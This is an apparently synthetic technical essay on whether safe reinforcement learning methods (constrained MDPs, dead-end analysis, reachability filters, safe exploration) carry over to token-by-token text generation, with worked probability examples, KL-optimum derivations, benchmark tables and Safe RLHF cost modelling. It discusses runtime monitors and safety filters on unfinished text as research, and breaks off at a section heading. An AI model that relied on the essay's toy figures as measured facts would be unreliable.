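# Where Treating Text Generation as a Sequential Decision Problem Misleads Safety Work

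## Text generation as a series of decisions, and the tools of safe reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the routine picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

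Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner makes a sequence of choices, each affecting what comes later, and discovers by trial and error which ones lead to reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the learner may cause. Many of its methods come from work on robots, aircraft and hospital patients. Since a language model also produces its output step by step, researchers have described writing as a series of decisions and applied the same safety methods to it. The description is mathematically sound, but whether a guarantee about a robot still means anything for a paragraph depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook when applying the methods to text.

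### The parts of a decision process

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. For example, when doctors treat a patient in intensive care for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the state is the patient's condition at a given hour and the action is the treatment. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next condition, and the reward is a number attached to what happens, such as −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise.

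"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state must depend only on the present state and action. If the patient's history matters, the modeller has to include it in the state.

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, written π(a | s). To compare policies one needs the return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

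The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from s when the first action is a and later actions follow π.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses the reward just described, −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, so each value is minus a probability of death. V^π(s) is minus the probability that the patient dies if the doctors carry on as they usually do. The optimal value V*(s) assumes the best possible treatment from here on, so it is minus the lowest death probability that anyone could achieve. A patient may be very likely to die under ordinary care but still have a good chance of surviving with the best possible treatment.

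### The same parts in text

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a small example in which the prompt is "The color of the sky". The model adds "is" and then "blue", and each addition produces a new state. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, the policy is the model's next-token distribution, and the transition only appends the token.

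| Part | Intensive care | Text, token by token | Text, whole response at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The patient's condition | The prefix | The prompt |
| Action | A treatment | The next token | The entire response |
| Transition | The body's reaction, uncertain | Append the token, certain | None, the episode is over |
| Reward | −1 at death | Usually one score at the end | One score |
| Policy | The doctors' practice | Next-token distribution | Distribution over responses |

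The transition row is unusual because choosing a token fully determines the next prefix, whereas doctors who choose a drug must wait to see its effect. All the randomness in text generation therefore comes from the policy. In Sun and van der Schaar's comparison of typical reinforcement learning tasks, language models and board games such as chess and Go have known transitions, while robots and most video games do not. Chaudhari and colleagues consider this certainty an advantage because it lets analysts use methods made for deterministic processes. But the certainty applies only within a single response. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the transition in a conversation also depends on the human's reply, and they exclude conversations from their formal set-up for that reason.

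Text generation also differs in size. The LLaMA models, an early open family from Meta, choose among about 32,000 tokens at every step, and any prompt is a possible starting state. Clay and colleagues estimate that a conversation of several turns could easily exceed 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in reinforcement learning's famous successes in games.

Text generation, unlike a game with a winner, has no built-in measure of whether the result is good. Sun and van der Schaar describe it as an MDP with its reward function missing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fine-tune language models, supplies the reward with a second network, called a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its score serves as the reward. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the people who later judge the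 language model may not share the preferences of those who supplied the comparisons.

A response is normally scored once, when it is complete. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes a training procedure that gives zero reward at every step except the last, then subtracts a small penalty at each token for drifting away from the model that training started from. The total that the algorithm adds up therefore includes these penalties as well as the final score. Some developers also use process reward models, which give partial credit for intermediate steps, such as those in a mathematical argument.

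Text generation can be described much more simply as a contextual bandit, in which a decision-maker sees a context, chooses one action, receives one reward, and is finished. The context is the prompt and the action is the whole response. According to *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), most classical RLHF work uses this formulation. Clay and colleagues start from the token-level MDP and argue that it reduces to a bandit because its transitions are deterministic and it has only a single final score.

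The two descriptions give every response the same probability. One multiplies the token probabilities together:

π(response | prompt) = π(token 1 | prompt) × π(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) uses this product and allows an action to be any run of tokens up to a fixed length. The modeller therefore chooses the size of an action, which could be a token, a sentence or an entire reply. This choice affects what one can do with the model, because a monitor could raise an alarm or a controller could step in at intermediate states, which the bandit lacks.

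### Four safety tools and where they came from

A constrained MDP keeps harm separate from reward. The policy should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, the cost, within a limit. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for nearing its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) explains that, for machines that work around people, stating a limit can be more convenient than designing one reward function that produces the right behaviour. However, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can meet such a limit on average and still take isolated unsafe actions.

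A dead end is a state from which every course of action leads to an undesired outcome. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop learners from wasting huge numbers of training steps on games they had already lost but not yet finished, and tested their method on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In the later sepsis work, a patient is in a dead end if they will die whatever the doctors do. Fatemi and colleagues estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients in that work reduced their chances of survival.

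Reachability analysis comes from control theory, where engineers need to prove that a system is safe but cannot simulate everything that might happen to it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The failure set contains every state in which they are closer than that. The analysis works backwards from this set to find the states from which the first aircraft cannot be sure of keeping its distance, however well its pilot flies. The result is a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system will enter the failure set within a time limit whatever the controller does. Engineers need the tube to build a safety filter, a monitor that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable.

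Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm during the trials. This is difficult because a learner has to select inputs with unpredictable consequences to learn about them, as *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) explains. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that most exploration methods assumed a world in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". That assumption is false for a robot helicopter, which cannot undo a crash. They proposed restricting the learner to policies that preserve, with a chosen probability, its ability to return to the starting state.

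### Why researchers carried them over

Convenience partly explains why researchers apply the tools of safe reinforcement learning to text generation. RLHF first became popular on simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later adapted it to language models, so people were already using states, rewards and policies to train these models. Adding a cost to the reward, or a second value function to the first, then looks like a small step.

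Another motivation was dissatisfaction with existing safeguards. Some methods reduce toxic output by blocking particular tokens. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* objects that these methods ignore the tokens still to come and the meaning of the complete passage. It instead discourages each token in proportion to how likely the finished text is to be toxic, much as Fatemi and colleagues discouraged treatments according to how likely the patient was to die.

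In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) objected that RLHF shapes a model during training but offers no safeguard while the model is writing, and that existing runtime methods often reacted only after unsafe text had appeared. Reachability seemed to offer a way to detect unsafe text several tokens ahead, early enough to halt or redirect it.

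In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious case for the transfer, arguing from the consequences of a model's outputs that the safety of generative AI is "inherently a sequential decision problem". Their clearest examples involve agents, meaning language models whose outputs include actions, such as tool calls, that change something outside the text. A shopping assistant that must leave its user enough money to live on fails if the user's bank balance falls below some threshold, and a list of forbidden words can't capture that condition. Refusal, the standard fallback, may not help either, because a car heading towards an obstacle at speed will crash if the model steering it declines to answer.

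This seems right for agents. Pandya and colleagues extend the claim to text that a person only reads, but their evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. They ran experiments in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. Only in the last does the model write advice for someone else to act on, and that person is steering a simulated car. The car has momentum and the road has obstacles, so there is a physical process for control theory to describe. An insulting paragraph involves no comparable process unless one models the person who reads it.

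### A two-sentence example

Suppose a model answers a prompt with exactly two sentences, each treated as one action. The first sentence is hostile with probability 0.2 and neutral with probability 0.8. After a hostile first sentence, the second continues the hostility with probability 0.9 and retracts it with probability 0.1. After a neutral first sentence, the second is hostile with probability 0.05 and neutral with probability 0.95. The text counts as harmful if the second sentence is hostile.

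"Hostile" here covers many different sentences. The 0.2 is the sum of the probabilities of all hostile openings, and the probability of each opening is the product of its token probabilities.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Continues the hostility | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | Yes |
| Hostile | Retracts it | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | No |
| Neutral | Hostile | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | Yes |
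| Neutral | Neutral | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | No |

The probability of a harmful text is therefore

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22.

A value function gives the same figure. If the cost is 1 when the text ends in hostility and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is 0.9 after a hostile opening and 0.05 after a neutral one. The expected cost at the prompt is the average of those two, weighted by how often each opening occurs. This averaging backwards, from later states to earlier ones, is the idea behind the Bellman equation, which underlies most of reinforcement learning.

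If we treat the example as a contextual bandit, it consists only of the four rows of the table, and the harmful rows total 0.22. The 0.9 no longer appears, because the bandit has no step between the sentences at which anyone could check the text. A monitor could use such a step. Hostile openings account for a fifth of the texts but 0.18 of the 0.22, about 82% of the harm, so an alarm after the first sentence would catch most of it. Some alarms would be false, since one in ten hostile openings ends in a retraction.

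The model also determines every number in the example. If further training cut the chance of continuing the hostility from 0.9 to 0.3, the total would fall to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.10, and no outside process would counteract the change. Doctors can likewise change their own practice, but they cannot change how a patient's body responds to a given treatment.

### What to ask of any transfer

Classical reachability methods assume a low-dimensional state, known dynamics and a hand-specified failure set, according to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026). All three are hard to satisfy for text, and the other three tools rely on similar assumptions. So the three assumptions are worth checking before trusting a safety result carried over from robotics to language.

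The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. When a model writes a single response, the full prefix meets this requirement, but a compressed summary of the prefix may not. For a shopping agent, the state has to include the bank balance.

The example's cost function treats a retracted insult as harmless, which is debatable. Someone who penalized each hostile sentence would end up training or filtering for something else. This problem rarely arises with collisions, but with text someone has to decide what counts as harm and when it has occurred.

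The dynamics a method assumes, meaning how one state leads to the next, have to match how the system actually runs. That includes whether the system samples its tokens or always takes the most probable one, and whether a user, a website or a piece of software can act between states.

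## Describing the process: states and transitions

When a model writes one response to one prompt, with no tools or interruptions, the state can be the full prefix. This makes text generation much easier to analyse than a robot's behaviour. It also makes some of the concepts that safety methods rely on trivial, because each new state is the old one with a token added.

### What the full prefix gives

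In text generation, transitions are known exactly. A roboticist has to estimate how a machine responds to its motors, and errors in that estimate carry over to any guarantee computed from it. An analyst of text generation needs only the policy's probabilities, and can usually read them off. However, Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that the software that runs a model and the software that trains it can give the same token different probabilities even when the weights are identical, because of rounding, compression and sampling settings. Anyone estimating the risk of a deployed model should therefore record the probabilities that the deployed sampler used.

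Prefixes also form a tree. Each prefix contains every token that led to it, so different token sequences never reach the same prefix, and no sequence returns to an earlier one. (Two token sequences can spell the same string, but the model receives them as different inputs.) Some proofs need this property. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) work backwards from the ends of the tree to prove that each token-level reward function has exactly one matching optimal Q-function. They note that the proof fails in MDPs where a state can recur.

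A robot can reach the same position and speed by many routes, and engineers can pool what they learn from all of them. In text generation, the state is the prefix, meaning all the text so far, and almost every prefix of significant length is new. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token continuations. An estimate of a prefix's risk therefore has to come from a network that generalises from other prefixes. Recovery is also different, because a robot that backs away from a ledge returns to where it was, while a model that retracts an insult reaches a new prefix that still contains the insult. Moldovan and Abbeel wanted a learner to keep its ability to return to the starting state, which a text generator cannot do because writing more only lengthens the prefix.

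Text generation trivially has the Markov property when the state is the entire text so far, because any process is Markov once its state includes its entire history. We therefore can't infer from the property how hard the rest of the text is to predict. In robotics the property is a substantive claim, for example that position and velocity are enough to predict the next moment, and a worn joint can make that claim false.

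Finally, software can save any prefix and continue from it as often as anyone likes, using only the compute needed to generate the continuations, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to yesterday's condition to try another drug. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used such restarts to measure prefix values directly. They took about 5,000 unfinished solutions to roughly 1,000 maths problems, had the model finish each one 20 times, and averaged the scores for each. The same procedure would estimate a prefix's probability of ending in harm, given a reliable way to label the endings. Restarts also make it possible to discard bad text and try again, which matters for safe exploration.

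### Does the sequence matter if the score comes at the end?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the usual MDP for language models is sequential only in appearance. They examine the version popularised by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and identify two structural assumptions. The first is that a state is only the prompt followed by the actions so far. The second is that reward arrives only at the end, when a checker marks the answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm spreads the credit evenly over all tokens.

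They argue that under these assumptions the MDP reduces to a contextual bandit, because writing a response amounts to building one large action piece by piece.

They next apply this to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

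If one response in five is correct, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage divided by its length.

The full objective also has a penalty for drifting from a reference model and a clipping rule that limits each update. Samineni and colleagues drop the penalty, citing evidence that it has little effect, and assume that updates stay inside the clipping range. Training then raises the log-probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers it for tokens in incorrect ones. This is very close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs after a checker has sorted them into correct and incorrect. They call this method filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, and their version of it weights correct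 and incorrect responses equally instead of using the group statistics.

They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives test accuracy in percent for Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
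|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, incorrect answers only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Filtered, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

The match also held on GSM8K for larger models. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO reached 92.1% and the filtered method 91.5%.

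GSM8K is a weak test of the claim, though. Training only on wrong answers did about as well as anything else there, so the benchmark barely separates the methods. A DeepSeek maths model went from 0.07% to 82.4% under GRPO, which looks more like learning the expected answer format than arithmetic. Countdown separates the methods better, and on the larger model GRPO beat the filtered method by 5.5 points. The filtered method also keeps GRPO's fresh sampling, clipping and correction for outdated samples, so it is as fair to call it a simple policy-gradient method as supervised fine-tuning.

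GRPO divides the advantage by response length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Samineni and colleagues found that wrong answers grew longer during training, and they attribute much of the well-known growth in the length of model reasoning to this bias. A penalty for harmful responses would presumably have the same bias if a developer also divided it by length.

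### The reply: prefixes still differ in value

Spreading credit evenly across a text is a feature of the training algorithm, not a property of text. Some unfinished solutions are much more likely to succeed than others, and a training method may use or ignore this difference.

Chen and colleagues offer evidence for both sides. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network called a critic to estimate the value of each prefix. On their maths benchmark, the critic's estimates for new problems were off by 0.161 on average, hardly better than the 0.164 from giving every prefix its group's average score. So PPO, though formulated as a sequential method, worked much like a bandit method in practice. They then tried a simple rule that pools solutions that have produced the same intermediate numbers, which reduced the error to 0.136. Adding the rule to GRPO improved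 five of six rows of maths results by between 1.2 and 3.1 percentage points. The rule did not improve value estimates on science questions, where such numbers are rare.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more striking example. The model sees a graph with several paths leading out from a centre and must write the path that ends at a given goal. Ordinary pre-training teaches it the shortcut of picking the first step at random and following that path to its end, which succeeds one time in d when there are d paths. Two methods that adjust the model from whole-path feedback, REINFORCE and RPO, never did better than that. Methods that learned the value of each prefix and used it to steer the choice of token came close to perfect accuracy. The first token determines the outcome in this task, so the task is unusually favourable to prefix values, but the result does show that the steps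 can matter even when the only score comes at the end.

The bandit argument applies to training methods that score only complete texts, but it does not undermine monitors that evaluate unfinished ones.

### Two readings of one optimum

The whole-text and token-by-token descriptions can be reconciled exactly for a common training objective. Let x be the prompt, y the response, r(x, y) its score and π_ref the model that training started from. KL-regularised training maximises

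J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where the averages are over responses from π. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. Because the probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, so the per-token penalties add up to this whole-text penalty.

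To find the optimum, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from π_ref and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Training cannot change the first term, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the original model with each text's probability reweighted by exp(r/β).

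This also fixes the value of every prefix. Take a prefix s and add up π* over all the texts that begin with it. The total is π_ref's probability of reaching s, times the average of exp(r/β) over π_ref's completions of s, divided by Z. So define

V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) | s],

with the average over completions by π_ref. Dividing the total for s followed by token a by the total for s gives the optimal next-token rule:

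π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β).

Zhou and colleagues derive the same value from the Bellman equations, and their derivation shows the role of determinism. In a general MDP, the value has to be computed step by step, averaging over possible next states each time. When the next state is certain, those averages disappear and the recursion reduces to one average over finished texts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the value in both forms.

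In the two-sentence example from the previous section, if harmful texts score −1, the rest score 0, and β = 0.5, the formula implies that training multiplies the weight of a harmful text by exp(−2), or about 0.135.

| Prefix | Average score under the original model | V(s) | Chance of ending in harm, before | Chance of ending in harm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0.22 | 0.037 |
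| Hostile opening | −0.90 | −0.75 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Neutral opening | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

Training cuts overall harm to about a sixth of its original level, mostly by reducing the probability of a hostile opening from 0.2 to about 0.055. When a hostile opening does occur, it still leads to harm more than half the time.

V(s) differs from the plain average score because it accounts for the trained model avoiding harm later on. Zhou and colleagues criticise two earlier steering methods for using the plain average, which does not in general lead to π*. V approaches the plain average as β grows large, and the score of the best available completion as β approaches zero.

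Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prefer the whole-text reading and say outright that language models have no notion of state. They treat the original model as a prior belief about text, the score as evidence and π* as the updated belief. Without the KL term, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, which they argue is undesirable even when the score is perfect. They therefore consider the KL term essential and reinforcement learning merely one way to describe the result.

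Rafailov and colleagues take the token-level reading and show that any language model's raw output scores can be interpreted as optimal Q-values for some reward function. They apply this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The false tokens stood out in the trained model's log-probability ratios, although training had only compared whole summaries. They give only a few such examples, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

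For plain text, I see no need to choose between the two readings, since both describe the same π*. The whole-text version is useful for estimating how often a fully trained model would produce harm, and the prefix version for deciding where to intervene. But π* is a limit that real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early, and that such limiting results only suggest how trained models behave.

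### Every continuation has positive probability

Because the exponential in π* is never zero, optimal training with any finite penalty makes a harmful text rarer but cannot remove it. Korbak and colleagues describe a hard constraint as an alternative. It gives every text with a curse word probability zero and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. Ordinary scores don't give any text probability zero, and neither does the network itself.

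A language model turns a raw score zᵢ for each token into a probability with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Every token with a finite score has a positive probability. The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. The model can therefore produce any continuation from any prefix, within the length limit. Rounding in real software may turn some extremely small probabilities into zeros, but this does not guarantee safety.

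This makes yes/no reachability uninformative. Harm can follow any prefix, and it can also be avoided as long as the text so far doesn't already count as harmful and there is room to finish it harmlessly. For a controller that can choose any token, the backward reachable tube therefore contains only prefixes where the failure has already happened or no room remains to repair it. By contrast, when two aircraft are on a collision course, momentum rules out some manoeuvres.

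Prefixes differ in how probable their bad continuations are. A continuation of ten tokens, each with probability 10⁻⁶, has probability 10⁻⁶⁰, so it is possible but will never happen in practice. Positive probability also means little in training. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that began with a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller model that began at 0.5% never learned to. The models differed in more than their starting probability, so these figures don't locate a threshold. Clay and colleagues also found that partial credit for near misses can teach behaviour that a model almost never produces at first.

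Truncated sampling makes some texts unreachable, so it is again meaningful to ask whether a model can produce a given text at all. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Greedy decoding is top-k sampling with k = 1, and leaves a single path through the tree.

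The results can be odd. Apply top-p to the two-sentence example, treating each kind of sentence as a single option:

| p | Options removed | Harm after a hostile opening | Overall harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.93 | Hostility after a neutral opening | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.85 | The same, and retraction after a hostile opening | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | Hostile openings, and hostility after a neutral one | Never occurs | 0 |

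Lowering p from 0.93 to 0.85 increases the harm because it removes the retraction, which was the less likely continuation, so a hostile opening always ends badly. The numbers are only illustrative, since real samplers truncate tokens rather than sentences, but truncation generally removes rare recoveries along with rare failures.

The certainty in the third row also depends on what chooses the tokens. It holds for the model running under that sampler, but a safety filter that can insert any sentence could still add the retraction. Anyone making a reachability claim about text therefore has to state both the sampling settings and the set of tokens the controller may use.

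### When the prefix is no longer the whole state

All of this assumes that nothing outside the model acts until the response is finished. Chaudhari and colleagues restrict their formal treatment to a single turn for simplicity. The convenient properties start to fail once a user replies or a tool returns a result.

| | Single response | Robot | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the next state known? | Yes, exactly | Only by estimate | Not before the tool answers |
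| Can two routes lead to the same state? | No | Yes | Not in the transcript, but yes in the world |
| Is the whole state visible? | Yes | Through imperfect sensors | Only what the tools report |
| Can one restore an earlier state? | Yes | Slowly, if at all | The transcript yes, the world only in a sandbox |

An analyst can still write a conversation as a growing prefix, adding each user message when it arrives. But the user chooses that message, and the analyst has no formula for the choice. The analyst can restore the transcript and generate a different answer, but can't return a person to the state they were in before reading the first one. A simulated user can be restarted, but it relies on a model of human behaviour that may be wrong.

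Tool results can also make the two readings of π* disagree. Zhang's token-by-token identities hold with tools only if the history fully determines each result. When results are random, the whole-text formula can shift probability between outcomes the model cannot control.

Suppose the model's only action is to place an order, and the order fails half the time. A failure scores −1 and a success scores 0, so the expected score is −0.5. With β = 1, the prefix formula gives log(0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5) ≈ −0.38, and with β = 0.1 it gives about −0.07. The formula understates the risk because it treats the tool's random failures as something the model could learn to control. The Bellman equations avoid this by taking a plain average over the tool's possible results and applying the exponential average only to the model's choices. Anyone who estimates prefix values for an agent by sampling complete runs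 should check which average the method uses.

Hidden facts cause a different problem, because an agent's prefix records only what it has observed, and the same record can fit several states of the world. Two shopping assistants might have identical transcripts, but if one user's partner has just emptied the joint account, the next purchase is ruinous for that user and harmless for the other. If the failure set is defined by the bank balance, no set of prefixes can represent it exactly. Similarly, a question about drug doses may come from a nurse or from someone planning to take an overdose. Researchers call such a process a partially observable MDP. One can at best assign each possible world a probability based on the record, and those probabilities depend on assumptions about users and tools that the token-level description doesn't supply.

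Many systems delete the oldest messages in a long conversation, or replace them with a summary, when the input grows too long. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at the start and the summary leaves it out. The model's next token depends only on what remains in its input, so it might still be possible to predict the model's words from that input, but whether a recipe it suggests is dangerous depends on the missing message. Different histories can also now produce the same input, so the states no longer form a tree. Methods that use a network's latent embeddings as states, as in reachability work, risk a similar loss of information.

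### Experiments with explicit states

A full history may be Markov and still be a poor state to learn from. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, tested this by giving models a compact state instead of the full history. They began with a toy combination lock where a small network has to make ten correct choices in a row and any error sends it back to the start. A network that saw its current position learned the sequence within 30,000 training steps, while one that saw only its past actions still failed after 800,000.

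They then trained two language models on three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes into place) and Futoshiki (filling a number grid subject to inequalities). One version was given the starting board and all moves so far, another only the current board, and a third the current board plus every past board and move. All were trained with GRPO and rewarded only for solving the puzzle. At test time a separate model predicted the board after each move, so the current board was an estimate. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 128 attempts at each puzzle.

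| Model and input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, moves only | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, all boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, moves only | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current board | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |

The starting board and the moves determine the current board, so the first version had all the information needed, but the model had to work out the current board itself and often could not. The third version shows that most of the gain came from providing the current board, and that removing the redundant history usually helped further.

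Yuan and Xie did not let the models reason in writing before a move, because models that can do so tend to track the board in their reasoning. This set-up favours explicit states, and the gap might be much smaller for a model that can keep its own notes. Puzzles also have an exact board, and there is no agreed equivalent for an essay or an argument. Agent tasks often do have one. For a programming task, Yuan and Xie suggest using the current code and its error logs as the state.

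Their theory also bounds the performance lost when the compact state is predicted incorrectly. If the predicted state is wrong with probability at most ε at each of H steps, this bound grows by 2H³ε. Total reward in their setting is at most H, so this term alone makes the bound useless unless ε is below 1/(2H²). For a task of 50 steps, that means fewer than one error in 5,000 predictions. This is a worst-case bound, and the puzzle results show that an imperfect predictor can work well. But a safety guarantee built on a summary of the conversation would need a measured error rate for the summary, and for most text nobody has defined what a correct summary would contain.

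## Defining the harm: what to charge for, and when

Safe reinforcement learning usually assumes that someone has already specified the unsafe states, and that a cost adds up as the system enters them. For a robot, both are often easy to supply. Anyone with a radar reading can check whether two aircraft are too close, for instance. The hard part is predicting how the machine will move. With text it is the other way round, because the dynamics of a single response are exact but whether the result is harmful is a judgement about meaning. (The contrast isn't absolute. A household robot told not to make a mess has a rather vague failure set too.)

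*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) shows how much people disagree about such judgements. Its 70 annotators had passed a screening test and worked from a guide with 14 categories of harm, in which a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Even so, they agreed with one another about safety only 66.53% of the time, when random choices between two options would agree half the time. The categories are also debatable. One covers discussions of divisive topics or political ideologies, so a fair summary of an election campaign might count as unsafe. The unsafe set for text therefore depends on a written policy and on how a particular group of people interprets it.

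### Turning judgements into a cost

To use these judgements in training, Dai and colleagues fit a cost model, a network that scores how harmful a response is. Annotators first label each response harmful or harmless, then say which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful. The comparisons enter through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores:

P(a is more harmful than b) = σ(C(a) − C(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

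Only the difference between the scores matters here. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, so comparisons can't determine where harm begins. The labels supply that boundary. Dai and colleagues imagine a reference response y₀ that lies exactly between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labelling a response y harmful then amounts to ranking it above y₀:

P(y is harmful) = σ(C(y) − C(y₀)) = σ(C(y)).

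Nobody has to write y₀, because only its score appears in the formula. For a pair in which annotators judged a more harmful than b, the training loss is

L = −log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a C(a)) − log σ(s_b C(b)),

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. A response then counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, adopt the same reference response and the same rule.

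A harm threshold of zero loses its meaning without labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains its cost model on comparisons alone but still sets the threshold at zero. Nothing in the comparison loss puts the boundary there, so a developer who trains this way would need labelled examples to find it.

Even with labels, the cost score mixes how bad a text is with how sure people are that it is bad. Under the formula above, a score of 2 means an 88% probability that an annotator would call the response harmful, and a score of 4 means 98%, but the second response isn't twice as harmful. A mild insult that everyone would flag could outscore dangerous advice that half the annotators would miss, although the comparisons work against this by rewarding scores that follow severity. A count of collisions doesn't have this ambiguity, and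 adding collisions together makes sense, while adding these scores may not.

Dai and colleagues' cost model is also only moderately accurate. On test data pooled from all three rounds of training, it ranked 70.44% of pairs in the same order as the annotators and matched 85.83% of the safety labels.

### Can a safe response get an unsafe score?

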